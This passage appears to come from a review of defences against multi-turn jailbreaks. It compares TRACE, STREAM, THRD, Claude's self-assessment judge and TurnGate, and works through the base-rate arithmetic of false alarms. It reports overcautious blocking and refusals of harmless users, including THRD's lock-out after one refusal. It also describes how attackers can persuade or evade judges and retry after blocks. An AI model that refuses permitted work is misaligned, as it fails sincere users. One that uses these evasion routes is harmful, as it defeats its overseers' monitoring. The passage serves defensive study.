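The researchers tested TRACE against seven automated attack methods. TRACE reduced their average success rate from 74.9 percent without a defence to 14.5 percent. The rate was 31.4 percent with STAIR, another defence that makes the model reason before it replies, and 29.0 percent when TRACE had only the first stage of training. Two of the seven methods were not used in training. TRACE reduced the success rate of one from 80.8 to 20.0 percent and of the other from 48.3 to 19.2 percent. The same training worked about as well on Qwen3-8B.

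TRACE achieved this with little loss of helpfulness. It answered 93.3 percent of harmless but sensitive requests in full, compared with 93.0 percent for the undefended model and 53.1 percent for STAIR. Its accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 81.1 to 79.6 percent. The main drawback is delay, because the model must write its hidden assessment before the user sees anything. In ordinary conversations, the assessment averages 251 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

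Those harmless requests were all single messages, so the test doesn't show how TRACE treats a nurse or a novelist who spends an hour on a sensitive subject. Miah and colleagues also report that the model found cues in almost no turns of harmless multi-turn conversations, while in attacks the share of turns with a cue rose from 4 percent at the first turn to 85 percent at the seventh. They conclude that the cues indicate manipulation rather than sensitive topics, but the comparison can't support this if it used the ordinary conversations they collected, which avoid sensitive topics.

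### STREAM and THRD

A separate judge can protect a chatbot that the operator can't retrain. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents STREAM, a defence in which a small model reads the conversation and adds a warning to the user's latest message if it detects malicious intent. The chatbot still writes the response, so it can still answer the user after a mistaken warning, but it can also ignore a correct one.

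Human annotators labelled each turn of 2,177 training conversations drawn from known attack methods. They knew the attacker's goal from the start, which makes early turns look more suspicious than they would to a reader who didn't know it. With GPT-4.1 as the chatbot, STREAM reduced the average success rate of three attack methods from 83.3 to 40.7 percent, a relative reduction that the paper gives as 51.2 percent. Without the training, the same small model reduced the average only to 79.3 percent.

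STREAM also lowered GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 91.3 to 87.2 percent, probably because the judge added warnings to some questions even though they were harmless. The paper doesn't measure refusals of sensitive but harmless requests, where such mistakes would probably be more common.

*THRD* needs no training. It uses prompts to obtain three judgements: how risky the current message is, whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and whether the chatbot's last reply might help someone cause harm. The message receives a rating *R* from 1 to 5. The other two judgements, carried over from the previous turn, combine into a number *H*, which is zero if neither found a problem. The risk at the current turn is:

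*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

If *H* is 2, a message rated 1 gets a total of 3, a message rated 3 gets 4, and a message rated 5 stays at 5. The history therefore raises the total most when the current message looks innocent, as it usually does in a multi-turn attack. THRD adds a penalty when the risk has risen over three turns. The condition, as written in the paper, also applies if the risk has stayed the same, which could happen when a nurse asks a series of similar questions about doses.

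Depending on the total, THRD answers normally, answers with safety constraints or refuses. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation. The paper justifies this by arguing that later messages are probably part of the same attack and that judging them afresh would give the attacker more chances. But a sincere user who is wrongly refused once also gets no more answers in that conversation. If a judge had a 2 percent chance of wrongly refusing each message, about 33 percent of sincere users would be locked out within 20 messages (1 − 0.98²⁰).

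With THRD, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused rose by 2.8 percentage points on each of two models. The test again used single messages, so it doesn't measure the lock's drawbacks. Most mistakes came from words such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. The best of several revised prompts shifted attention from keywords to the structure of the request and reduced these mistakes.

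Researchers tested all three defences against X-Teaming, a method in which several language models plan and revise an attack together.

| Defence | Chatbot | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8% | 20.8% |
| STREAM | GPT-4.1 | 100% | 90% |
| THRD | Llama 3 8B | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| THRD | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 4.0% |

The experiments used different harmful requests and different definitions of success, so the table is only a rough comparison. STREAM's result is weak even though Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the worst of ten harmfulness ratings. THRD's lock probably explains part of its strong result, since an attacker can't try a revised approach in the same conversation after a refusal.

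### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic has used a judge on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or Claude's answer, and neither becomes part of the conversation.

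Assessing the conversation this way takes little computation because the servers still hold the results of Claude's processing of it, so Claude doesn't have to read it again. The added computation is under 2 percent, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) and the Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo's report *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. Anthropic's earlier safeguards added about 24 percent, according to the newspaper. An assessment is about ten tokens long, according to both sources. That is too short for a sentence of explanation, so Claude presumably writes one only when it finds a problem.

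Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive judge flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement between two judges, so an attack that both miss doesn't count as a miss, and an attack that only self-assessment catches may count as a false positive. Most conversations are harmless, so even a 1 percent false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

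According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to write the assessments by imitating those of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had applied Anthropic's detailed safety rules to example conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for a valid format, a correct flag, the right category and subcategory of harm, a correct statement of whether it had refused, and a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

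Larger models made much better judges. In a test of four sizes, recall at a 1 percent false positive rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still recognised these kinds of misuse almost as well, with recall for fraud between 80 and just over 90 percent. This is good evidence that a judge can apply its general understanding of harm beyond its safety training. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen kinds of misuse, because any large language model's pretraining text includes a lot about fraud and hacking.

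The system has found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports that the system detected more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and that in September it helped uncover a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

### Reviewing afterwards and blocking live

Self-assessment flags conversations for later investigation, while separate safeguards handle live blocking, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks, the attacks' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent, according to 凤凰网. A blocked attacker learns immediately which message caused the block and can try other wordings until one works.

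A judge that catches 78 percent of harmful attempts is a poor barrier to a persistent attacker but a good way of finding one. If an attacker makes five independent attempts and the judge blocks live, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71 percent. If the judge flags attempts silently instead, the attacker stays unnoticed only if the judge misses all five, and the chance of that is 0.22⁵, or about 0.05 percent.

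A silent flag comes too late when a single reply, such as detailed instructions for a weapon, can do serious harm. The system must block those replies live, even though blocking gives attackers feedback. A fraud operation that depends on thousands of messages does most of its harm over time, so finding it after the first few dozen is still worthwhile.

Mistakes in the two jobs also affect sincere users differently. A mistaken live block interrupts them and denies them an answer. A mistaken silent flag doesn't interrupt them, but a stranger may read the conversation, and they have no chance to explain.

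### Weaknesses of model judges

The judge reads the same text that was meant to persuade the chatbot. If an attacker has convinced Claude that a request belongs to an authorised security test, that argument is still in the transcript when Claude assesses it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency, since the method assumes that Claude will reject the attacker's framing after brief reflection. Models are more reliable as evaluators, which suggests that Claude often will, but an attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the format of TRACE's hidden assessment could try to manipulate it, or avoid the eleven cues. Their tests included no attacks designed to do this, so the results provide little evidence of how well TRACE would resist them.

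A separate judge model may be harder to persuade because it has not already agreed to help the user. But it still reads the attacker's arguments, and it often has to be smaller to keep costs down. O'Shei recommends combining self-assessment with controls that no argument can change.

The judge may also miss the same attacks as the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 10 percent of attacks and its judge fails to recognise 20 percent of them. If the failures are unrelated, 2 percent of attacks get past both, but if the judge misses every attack that fools the chatbot, 10 percent do. A model that doesn't recognise a code name for a poison when it answers a question probably won't recognise it when it judges the conversation. Training a judge on another model's verdicts can also pass on that model's gaps. TRACE learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, and Claude's self-assessment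 learned from Mythos Preview's.

A language model used as a judge may also favour its own work, though for some models this bias seems small. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and clearer for the earlier Haiku 4.5. An unbiased judge can still miss what it doesn't understand. Human review can catch some of these errors, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company uses it as a check when its models grade Claude's replies in safety evaluations.

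The reasons a judge gives may not be what produced its verdict. Miah and colleagues cite earlier research in which models wrote reasoning to justify answers they had already reached. TRACE's instructions therefore require the judge to write its reasoning before its score. This order lets the reasoning influence the score but doesn't guarantee that it will, and none of the three training rewards checks the argument for either reading of the conversation. In STREAM, people chose the labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to fit them, so the judge learned from explanations that hadn't influenced the labels.

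A reviewer can test the judge's explanation by changing the fact it mentions. If the judge flagged the phishing conversation because the recipient was an outsider, replacing that person with an employee should lower the score. If the score stays the same, something else caused the flag, perhaps the word "phishing", and the judge will probably flag honest security trainers too.

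## Choosing the turn at which to step in

A live safeguard has to decide both whether and when to act. If it ends the phishing conversation at turn 3, where the user asks how firms run practice exercises, it will mostly turn away real trainers. If it acts after the chatbot has answered turn 5, the user already has the phishing message. Detection lead, the measure of SafeDream's timeliness, captures only the problem of acting too late, because an earlier alarm always scores better.

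Mathematicians call deciding when to step in a stopping problem. At each turn, the system either passes the chatbot's reply or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation. Waiting provides more evidence about the user but gives them another reply. The best turn to block depends on how bad it would be to block a good-faith user, miss an attack or block an attack too soon.

### The closure turn

In *One Turn Too Late* (2026), Shen, Wei and colleagues present TurnGate, a detector that tries to block at exactly the closure turn. Let *g* be a harmful goal and *x*ₜ the conversation up to turn *t*, including the reply that the chatbot has drafted but not yet delivered. Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) is 1 if all this material together is enough to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is the first at which it is enough:

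*T* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

If the conversation never provides enough, *T* is infinite.

TurnGate checks the chatbot's draft reply because the same question can get a general warning or working instructions, and only the instructions could give the user enough to do harm. A detector that checks only the question may block a user even when the chatbot was about to answer safely. But checking the draft delays the reply, since the user sees nothing until the chatbot finishes the draft and TurnGate checks it. Shen and colleagues built TurnGate on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, partly to keep this delay short.

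In one of their examples, the user first asks how web applications protect cryptocurrency payments, then asks about a particular safeguard and mentions phishing, and finally asks how to use such safeguards to make a phishing site convincing. A monitor given only the user's messages blocked the second turn, although the chatbot's draft reply contained only defensive advice. Two detectors that were given the draft replies let the third turn through, but TurnGate blocked it. This case is easy because the user states the harmful purpose outright in the third message.

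### The objective and the rewards

The researchers express the costs in an objective that the detector should make as large as possible:

*J* = E{ *u*(pass) [good faith, never blocked] + *u*(hit) [attack, blocked at *T*] − *c*(false) [good faith, blocked] − *c*(miss) [attack, not blocked by *T*] − *c*(early) (1 − φ) [attack, blocked before *T*] }

Each square bracket is 1 if its description fits the conversation and 0 if not, so only one term counts per conversation. E is the average over all conversations. The first two terms reward letting a sincere user finish and stopping an attack at the right turn, and the other three are penalties. φ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives partial credit for an early block, and it increases as the block gets closer to the closure turn.

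Penalising early blocks, even of real attackers, makes the detector less likely to act while an attacker's messages still look just like a sincere user's.

The objective scores whole conversations, so the researchers divided it into a reward for each decision.

| Decision | Attack, before *T* | Attack, at *T* | Good-faith conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +*u*(pass) | −*c*(miss) | +*u*(pass) |
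| Block | −*c*(early) (1 − φ) | +*u*(hit) | −*c*(false) |

The relative sizes of the penalties matter as much as their signs. In an invented example, an attack reaches closure at turn 4, each correct pass earns 0.2, a correct block earns 1, *c*(early) is 1 and *c*(miss) is 2. Blocking at turn 4 earns 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. Blocking at turn 2, with φ = 0.5, earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Never blocking earns 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. If *c*(miss) were only 0.5, never blocking would earn 0.1, and training would favor letting this attack succeed over stopping it at turn 2.

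In training, the model first learned to imitate the correct decisions, with more weight on those that carried larger rewards or penalties. It then went through reinforcement learning on recorded conversations, where the value of a decision also includes the rewards of later turns. A pass at turn 3 therefore has a lower value if a miss follows at turn 4, which may teach a detector that often overlooks closure to block sooner.

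### Three ways to score the same block

Shen and colleagues evaluate timing with three versions of φ. If the detector blocks at turn *b*, before the closure turn, it scores 0 under the strict version, *b*/*T* under the linear version and (*b*/*T*)² under the quadratic version. Under all three, it scores 1 for blocking at the closure turn and 0 for blocking later or not at all. The project page, *TurnGate* (2026), illustrates them with a five-turn conversation that reaches closure at turn 4. The table gives the score for a block at each turn.

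| Block at turn | Strict | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict measure scores a block at turn 3 no higher than a missed attack, which makes sense for measuring precision but not safety. Under the linear measure, a detector that blocked every conversation at its first message would still score 0.25 here. The researchers therefore take the harmonic mean of the average timing score and the share of good-faith conversations that pass. They call the result F1, although it differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall.

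### Sixteen thousand simulated conversations

To train and test TurnGate, the researchers needed conversations with labelled closure turns. They took 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests from an existing collection, half of each about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. For each request, a program played the user and held 20 conversations with GPT-5.2, choosing each question based on the previous replies. This produced 8,000 attacks and 8,000 good-faith conversations. The good-faith conversations serve as hard negatives because they share the attacks' subjects and technical vocabulary.

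A language model was given the harmful goal and judged after each reply whether the conversation contained enough material to achieve it. The first turn with enough material became the closure turn, and the recording ended there. A second model then checked that the material was sufficient by that turn but not one turn earlier.

All 20 conversations from each request went into the same part of the data, so the detector wasn't trained on any request used to test it. But the test set's 1,200 or so attacks cover only 60 harmful requests, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

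### What TurnGate caught and when

The table gives the main results as percentages. Higher is better in the first column. The other three columns divide up the attacks, so they add up to 100 apart from rounding.

| Detector | Good faith passed | Attacks missed | Stopped early | Stopped at closure turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
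| Qwen3-4B with whole-conversation labels | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reads the draft | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2, infers the user's intention | 75.2 | 62.3 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reads only user messages | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

TurnGate stopped 82.3 percent of attacks before the decisive reply was sent, about half of them at the labelled turn. The paper's figures imply that its early blocks came about two turns too soon on average, when the conversation was a little less than halfway to closure. It also blocked 16.6 percent of good-faith conversations. These were hard negatives, so the rate for ordinary users would presumably be lower, but students of chemistry or computer security might well see a similar rate.

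Llama Guard rarely blocked sincere users, but it passed almost everything, so this result is not evidence that it can tell them from attackers. GPT-5.2 is a far larger model than TurnGate, but with only a prompt it either missed most of the attacks or blocked over a third of the good-faith conversations.

Reinforcement learning more than halved the share of attacks the detector missed and hardly changed the share of good-faith conversations it let through. Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate choices of turn, but the detector mainly became quicker to block. Misses fell by 20 percentage points, while early blocks rose by 13 points and blocks at the closure turn by only 7.

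The labels for individual turns made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same small model with one label for each whole conversation, it missed fewer attacks but blocked 63 percent of them early and stopped 39 percent of good-faith conversations. A whole-conversation label marks an attack as harmful but doesn't identify the turn at which it becomes harmful. A similar problem occurs in detecting adults who groom children online. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025), an existing classifier raised nearly half of its early alerts at messages in a catch-all category that doesn't necessarily indicate risk.

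These results don't show how much TurnGate gains from reading the draft. The GPT-5.2 monitor that read drafts missed far more attacks than the one given only the user's messages, but their instructions also differed. The first was instructed to check whether the current exchange produced harmful content, and the second whether the user's requests together served a malicious aim. A fair test would compare two versions of TurnGate, one trained with drafts and one without.

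How well TurnGate recognises closure also depends partly on the subject it was trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3 percent of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8 percent for one trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2 percent of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8 percent for the chemistry version. The two specialised versions passed 97.4 and 92.9 percent of good-faith conversations in their own subjects, more than the combined detector's 83.4 percent. An operator might therefore do better with a separate detector for each subject.

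### Against attackers who adapt

Attackers in recorded conversations can't react to a block, so Shen and colleagues also had the attacking program talk to a live chatbot guarded by TurnGate. After a block or an unhelpful reply, the program could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. It achieved 26 percent of its harmful goals when allowed five attempts at each, the smallest number tested, and just under 68 percent when allowed 25.

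TurnGate did better than the other defences at every budget. At the largest budget, the attacker succeeded about 77 percent of the time against the monitor that infers the user's intention, and almost as often against Qwen Guard as against no defence. But the attacker still beat TurnGate about two times in three, so TurnGate can only slow down a persistent program.

The test favours TurnGate in one respect, because it used the same kind of attacking program that generated TurnGate's training data. TurnGate also reduced the success of a different attacking program, but by less. On harmful requests from other collections, it lowered the attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories. One of the two exceptions was malware and hacking, even though half of TurnGate's training data was about cybersecurity.

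### Whether closure can be labelled

The definition of closure includes the goal *g*, which the labelling judge knew but a deployed detector doesn't. TurnGate has to infer from the conversation alone whether some harmful goal is now within reach. This would be a hard but well-defined task if the labels depended only on what the replies would enable.

The labels also depend on the goal the researchers gave the simulated user. In the good-faith conversations, the judge assessed whether the harmless question had received a good answer, not whether the replies would be enough to do harm. The researchers labelled all these conversations as never reaching closure. In one, a user interested in the sociology of drug trafficking asks when and where border enforcement has blind spots, and the reply explains how predictable migration spreads enforcement thin. Under its label, the correct decision is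 to pass. If the simulated user had been a smuggler, a judge who knew that might have marked the same reply as the closure turn.

TurnGate therefore learns partly to predict the kind of user, as well as to measure what the replies enable. An operator may want this, but it brings back the uncertainty about intent that the closure turn seemed to avoid.

In the phishing example, the sample addressed to all staff at turn 4 already contains everything a fraudster needs except the victim's name, which takes a minute to add. A judge who knew the user wanted to deceive the outsider could reasonably place closure at turn 4. But an honest trainer would receive the same reply at that turn, so a detector trained on this label would block the trainer too.

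Sufficiency also depends on what the user already knows. An experienced user may need only one missing detail, while a beginner may fail even with complete instructions. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure harm by how much a model's answers change what an adversary could already work out, and prove that limiting this change makes the model less useful to everyone. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn may vary with an attacker's prior knowledge and with the choice of judge, and describe their labels as estimates.

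Experiments with beginners show that people can have sufficient written instructions and still be unable to carry them out. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access didn't help beginners complete the main sequence of tasks. However, few people in either group completed it, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and those with access got further through the procedures. A judge can't determine from the text alone which readers could carry out the instructions.

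An alternative is to label a range of acceptable turns. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are chatbots that also operate software. Its harm window runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at either message counts as timely, but a flag at message 1 is too early and a flag at message 71 is too late.

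Even with this tolerance, timing remained difficult. The best-timed monitor in the main test caught 93 percent of attacks spread over several requests when it could flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations. But its first flag fell inside the window in only about half of the attacks, and most of the badly timed flags came too early. The start of the window is also uncertain, since two models that independently labelled 40 of the conversations chose exactly the same message in 67.5 percent of them.

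### Judging enabled harm instead of intent

Despite these difficulties, there is a good argument for judging what a reply enables instead of what the user intends. The operator can inspect the reply but not the user's mind. A false claim to be a nurse doesn't make dangerous instructions any safer, and the system can withhold them without accusing anyone. This approach also doesn't require determining whether or when the user's purpose changed.

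OpenAI adopted a version of this principle for the chatbot itself. The test in its policy is whether a reply would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to harmful action. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5, which was trained on this approach, gave safe answers to ambiguous requests 9 percentage points more often than o3, which was trained to refuse based on apparent intent. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but safety on ambiguous requests also improved in a controlled comparison that changed only the safety training. The unsafe answers that remained were also less harmful. On biology questions, the share of them that posed moderate or high harm fell from 42.7 to 14.7 percent.

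The approach works less well when the amount of detail is a poor guide to the danger. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on innocent, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. General answers to the ambiguous versions were often still unsafe, because they could reveal a useful weakness or strategy without giving any steps. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were much less likely to be unsafe.

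Detectors also react to how a request sounds, even when the agent does nothing harmful. Pramod and colleagues made copies of their attacks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors instructed to judge only the agent's actions still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies.

A system that considered only enabled harm would also give an attacker everything except the final piece, which the attacker may be able to find elsewhere. TurnGate's rewards encourage a system to do this because every pass before closure counts as a success.

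For many requests, the reply gives no indication of whether the user is acting in good faith. The phishing email at turn 5 would be the same whether it was sent to a consenting contractor or a victim. Uppaal and colleagues argue that help should vary with intent even when the task stays the same. A system that ignores intent must either help both the honest trainer and the fraudster or refuse them both.

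## False alarms and the rarity of real attacks

A detector that takes intent into account will sometimes flag an honest trainer as a fraudster. Because honest trainers far outnumber fraudsters, the detector can raise many more false alarms than true ones even if it wrongly flags only a small share of sincere users.

### Calculating precision from the base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Flagged adversarial conversations make up a share *rb* of all conversations, and flagged good-faith conversations make up a share *f*(1 − *b*). By Bayes' rule, precision is:

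precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 chatbot conversations is adversarial. A million conversations would then include 1,000 adversarial ones and 999,000 in good faith. A detector with a recall of 78 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the figures for Claude's self-assessment, would flag 780 of the adversarial conversations and 9,990 of the good-faith ones. Its precision would be 780 / 10,770, or 7.2 percent, so about 13 of every 14 flagged conversations would be in good faith.

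In a million conversations, 1,000 of them adversarial, SafeDream's recall of 88.7 percent and false positive rate of 7.9 percent would lead it to flag 887 adversarial conversations and 78,921 good-faith ones, a precision of 1.1 percent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Yan and colleagues measured the false positive rate on harmless conversations matched to the attacks by topic. But even a false positive rate one-tenth as high would give a precision of only 10 percent.

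The next table shows how precision changes with the base rate. The last column is for a hypothetical detector with a much lower false positive rate.

| Share of conversations that are adversarial | Recall 78%, false positives 1% | Recall 88.7%, false positives 7.9% | Recall 78%, false positives 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 56% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 10% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 1.1% | 61% |
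| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 13% |

Laboratory tests usually resemble the top row. Attacks made up about a fifth of the conversations that Highflame used to test DeepContext, and the detector's precision was 86 percent. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were adversarial, precision would be about 2 percent at the same recall and false positive rate.

Catching more attacks barely improves precision. If the detector in the first column caught every attack, its precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 7.2 to 9.1 percent. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise precision to 13.5 percent. For half of its flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent, close to the base rate.

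A detector with a precision of 7 percent can still be useful. A reviewer would find about one adversarial conversation in every 14 flagged, compared with one in every 1,000 chosen at random. But a system that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 13 sincere users for each adversarial one.

### How rare attacks are

Chatbot companies publish some counts of misuse, but these give a base rate only if the total number of conversations is also public. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Most came from matching files against known abuse images, which doesn't involve judging a conversation. Only 193 were in the category that covers grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child.

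Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but Anthropic selected the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical. The nearest thing to a measured rate is for biology, where Anthropic found about 35 separate, potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

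Even those 35 may not all have been adversarial. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic published five biology cases in detail and banned the users, who were working scientists, but could not "assert that they intended harm". If investigators with access to whole accounts can't determine whether users intended harm, nobody can calculate a detector's exact precision on the same traffic.

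The share of traffic that a detector flags does put a ceiling on the base rate. That share, *q*, is the sum of true and false flags:

*q* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

The base rate therefore can't exceed *q* / *r*. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. If it caught at least half of the harmful queries about weapons, those queries made up no more than 0.1 percent of the traffic. The true share could be far lower, since some of the refusals would presumably have been mistakes.

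An operator who knew *f* exactly could solve the equation for the base rate:

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

But when attacks are rare, small errors in the false positive rate *f* distort the estimate badly. Suppose that a detector with a recall of 78 percent flags 1.08 percent of conversations. If the false positive rate is 1 percent, the estimated base rate is 0.10 percent. If the false positive rate were 0.95 percent, the base rate would be 0.17 percent, and if it were 1.05 percent, 0.04 percent. People could instead read a random sample, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 they would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find ten adversarial ones.

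### One check at every turn

Most live detectors check every turn, so a long conversation gives them many chances to make a mistake. If each check has a false positive rate of *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If errors are independent across turns, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent per turn would wrongly flag 9.6 percent of 10-turn conversations, 18 percent of 20-turn conversations and 39 percent of 50-turn conversations. If the million conversations each lasted 20 turns, it would wrongly flag about 182,000 of them. Even if it caught every attack, its precision would be 0.5 percent. To wrongly flag only 1 percent of 20-turn conversations, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 percent per turn.

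A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. The 0.38 percent in *Constitutional Classifiers* is the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05 percent in Anthropic's later trial is a share of queries. If a conversation had eight queries and errors were independent, 0.05 percent per query would come to 0.4 percent per conversation, so the change of unit could explain much of the apparent improvement. The older figure is also imprecise, since 0.38 percent of 5,000 is only 19 conversations.

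An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold from whole conversations, as Schirmer and colleagues did. The operator bases it on the highest score that each good-faith conversation reaches at any turn. This threshold is higher than one chosen from single turns, so the detector misses more attacks.

### Why mistakes fall on the same people

A detector's errors at successive turns aren't independent in practice. If it misclassifies a nurse's question about fatal doses as an attack, it will probably misclassify the next question too, because the subject and vocabulary are the same. The nurse will probably also return the next day with similar questions.

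As an invented example, suppose that 95 percent of sincere users face a 0.2 percent chance of a false alarm at each turn, while the other 5 percent discuss subjects that resemble attacks and face a 16.2 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent per turn. Over 20 turns, the detector flags 3.9 percent of the first group and 97 percent of the second. Overall, it flags 8.6 percent of sincere users, less than half the 18 percent that independent errors would give, but more than half of the false alarms fall on the 5 percent whose subjects resemble attacks.

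False alarms most affect people whose ordinary work or worries involve harm. Security staff look for ways to break into their own systems, clinicians need to know what an overdose does, and biology students ask how viruses infect cells. Anthropic acknowledges that queries that are beneficial from security professionals and biology researchers could be dangerous from someone else. When the company later narrowed its biology classifier, it expected the change to help health professionals and people who were interpreting lab results, trying to understand symptoms or studying biology.

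There is less evidence about false alarms for novelists and people in distress. A novelist may need a believable poisoning scene, and a chatbot refused to write one survey respondent's gory scene. Someone in distress may describe self-harm or a partner's threats in detail. Emotional messages may partly explain why Sheta and colleagues' gradient detector gave harmless conversations such high scores, but the researchers didn't measure a false positive rate for people in distress.

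Users can also trigger a detector with text they didn't write. The cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, cover files, search results, connected tools and the model's stored memory, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. An analyst who asks for a summary of a malware report could be flagged because of the report's text.

There is little evidence on how false alarms vary with language and dialect. Patil warned that CivicShield might flag non-native speakers but didn't measure how often it did. SafeDialBench, one of the collections used to test SafeDream, contains conversations in two languages, but Yan and colleagues' main results combine both languages into one false positive rate of 6.6 percent.

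An overall flag rate can hide a large difference between groups. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. If speakers of one dialect wrote 1 percent of those conversations, a classifier could flag up to 10 percent of theirs without exceeding 0.1 percent overall.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it expected to flag many harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of competing frontier models. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead. The system refused flagged requests from developers who connected to the model directly, unless they had chosen a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)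 explains that the company put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and was switched to a weaker model, though the question soon got a normal answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on launch day, noted that examples of oversensitive filtering were already spreading online.

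Anthropic had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to go to the older model, whoever sent them, and the question about protein was certainly about biology. Flagging it was a false alarm only if the classifier was supposed to detect adversarial use, which is the standard used in the calculations above.

In Anthropic's early data, fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions. If the share had been exactly 5 percent, and 1 session in 1,000 was adversarial, at most 1 in 50 of the sessions with a fallback could have been adversarial.

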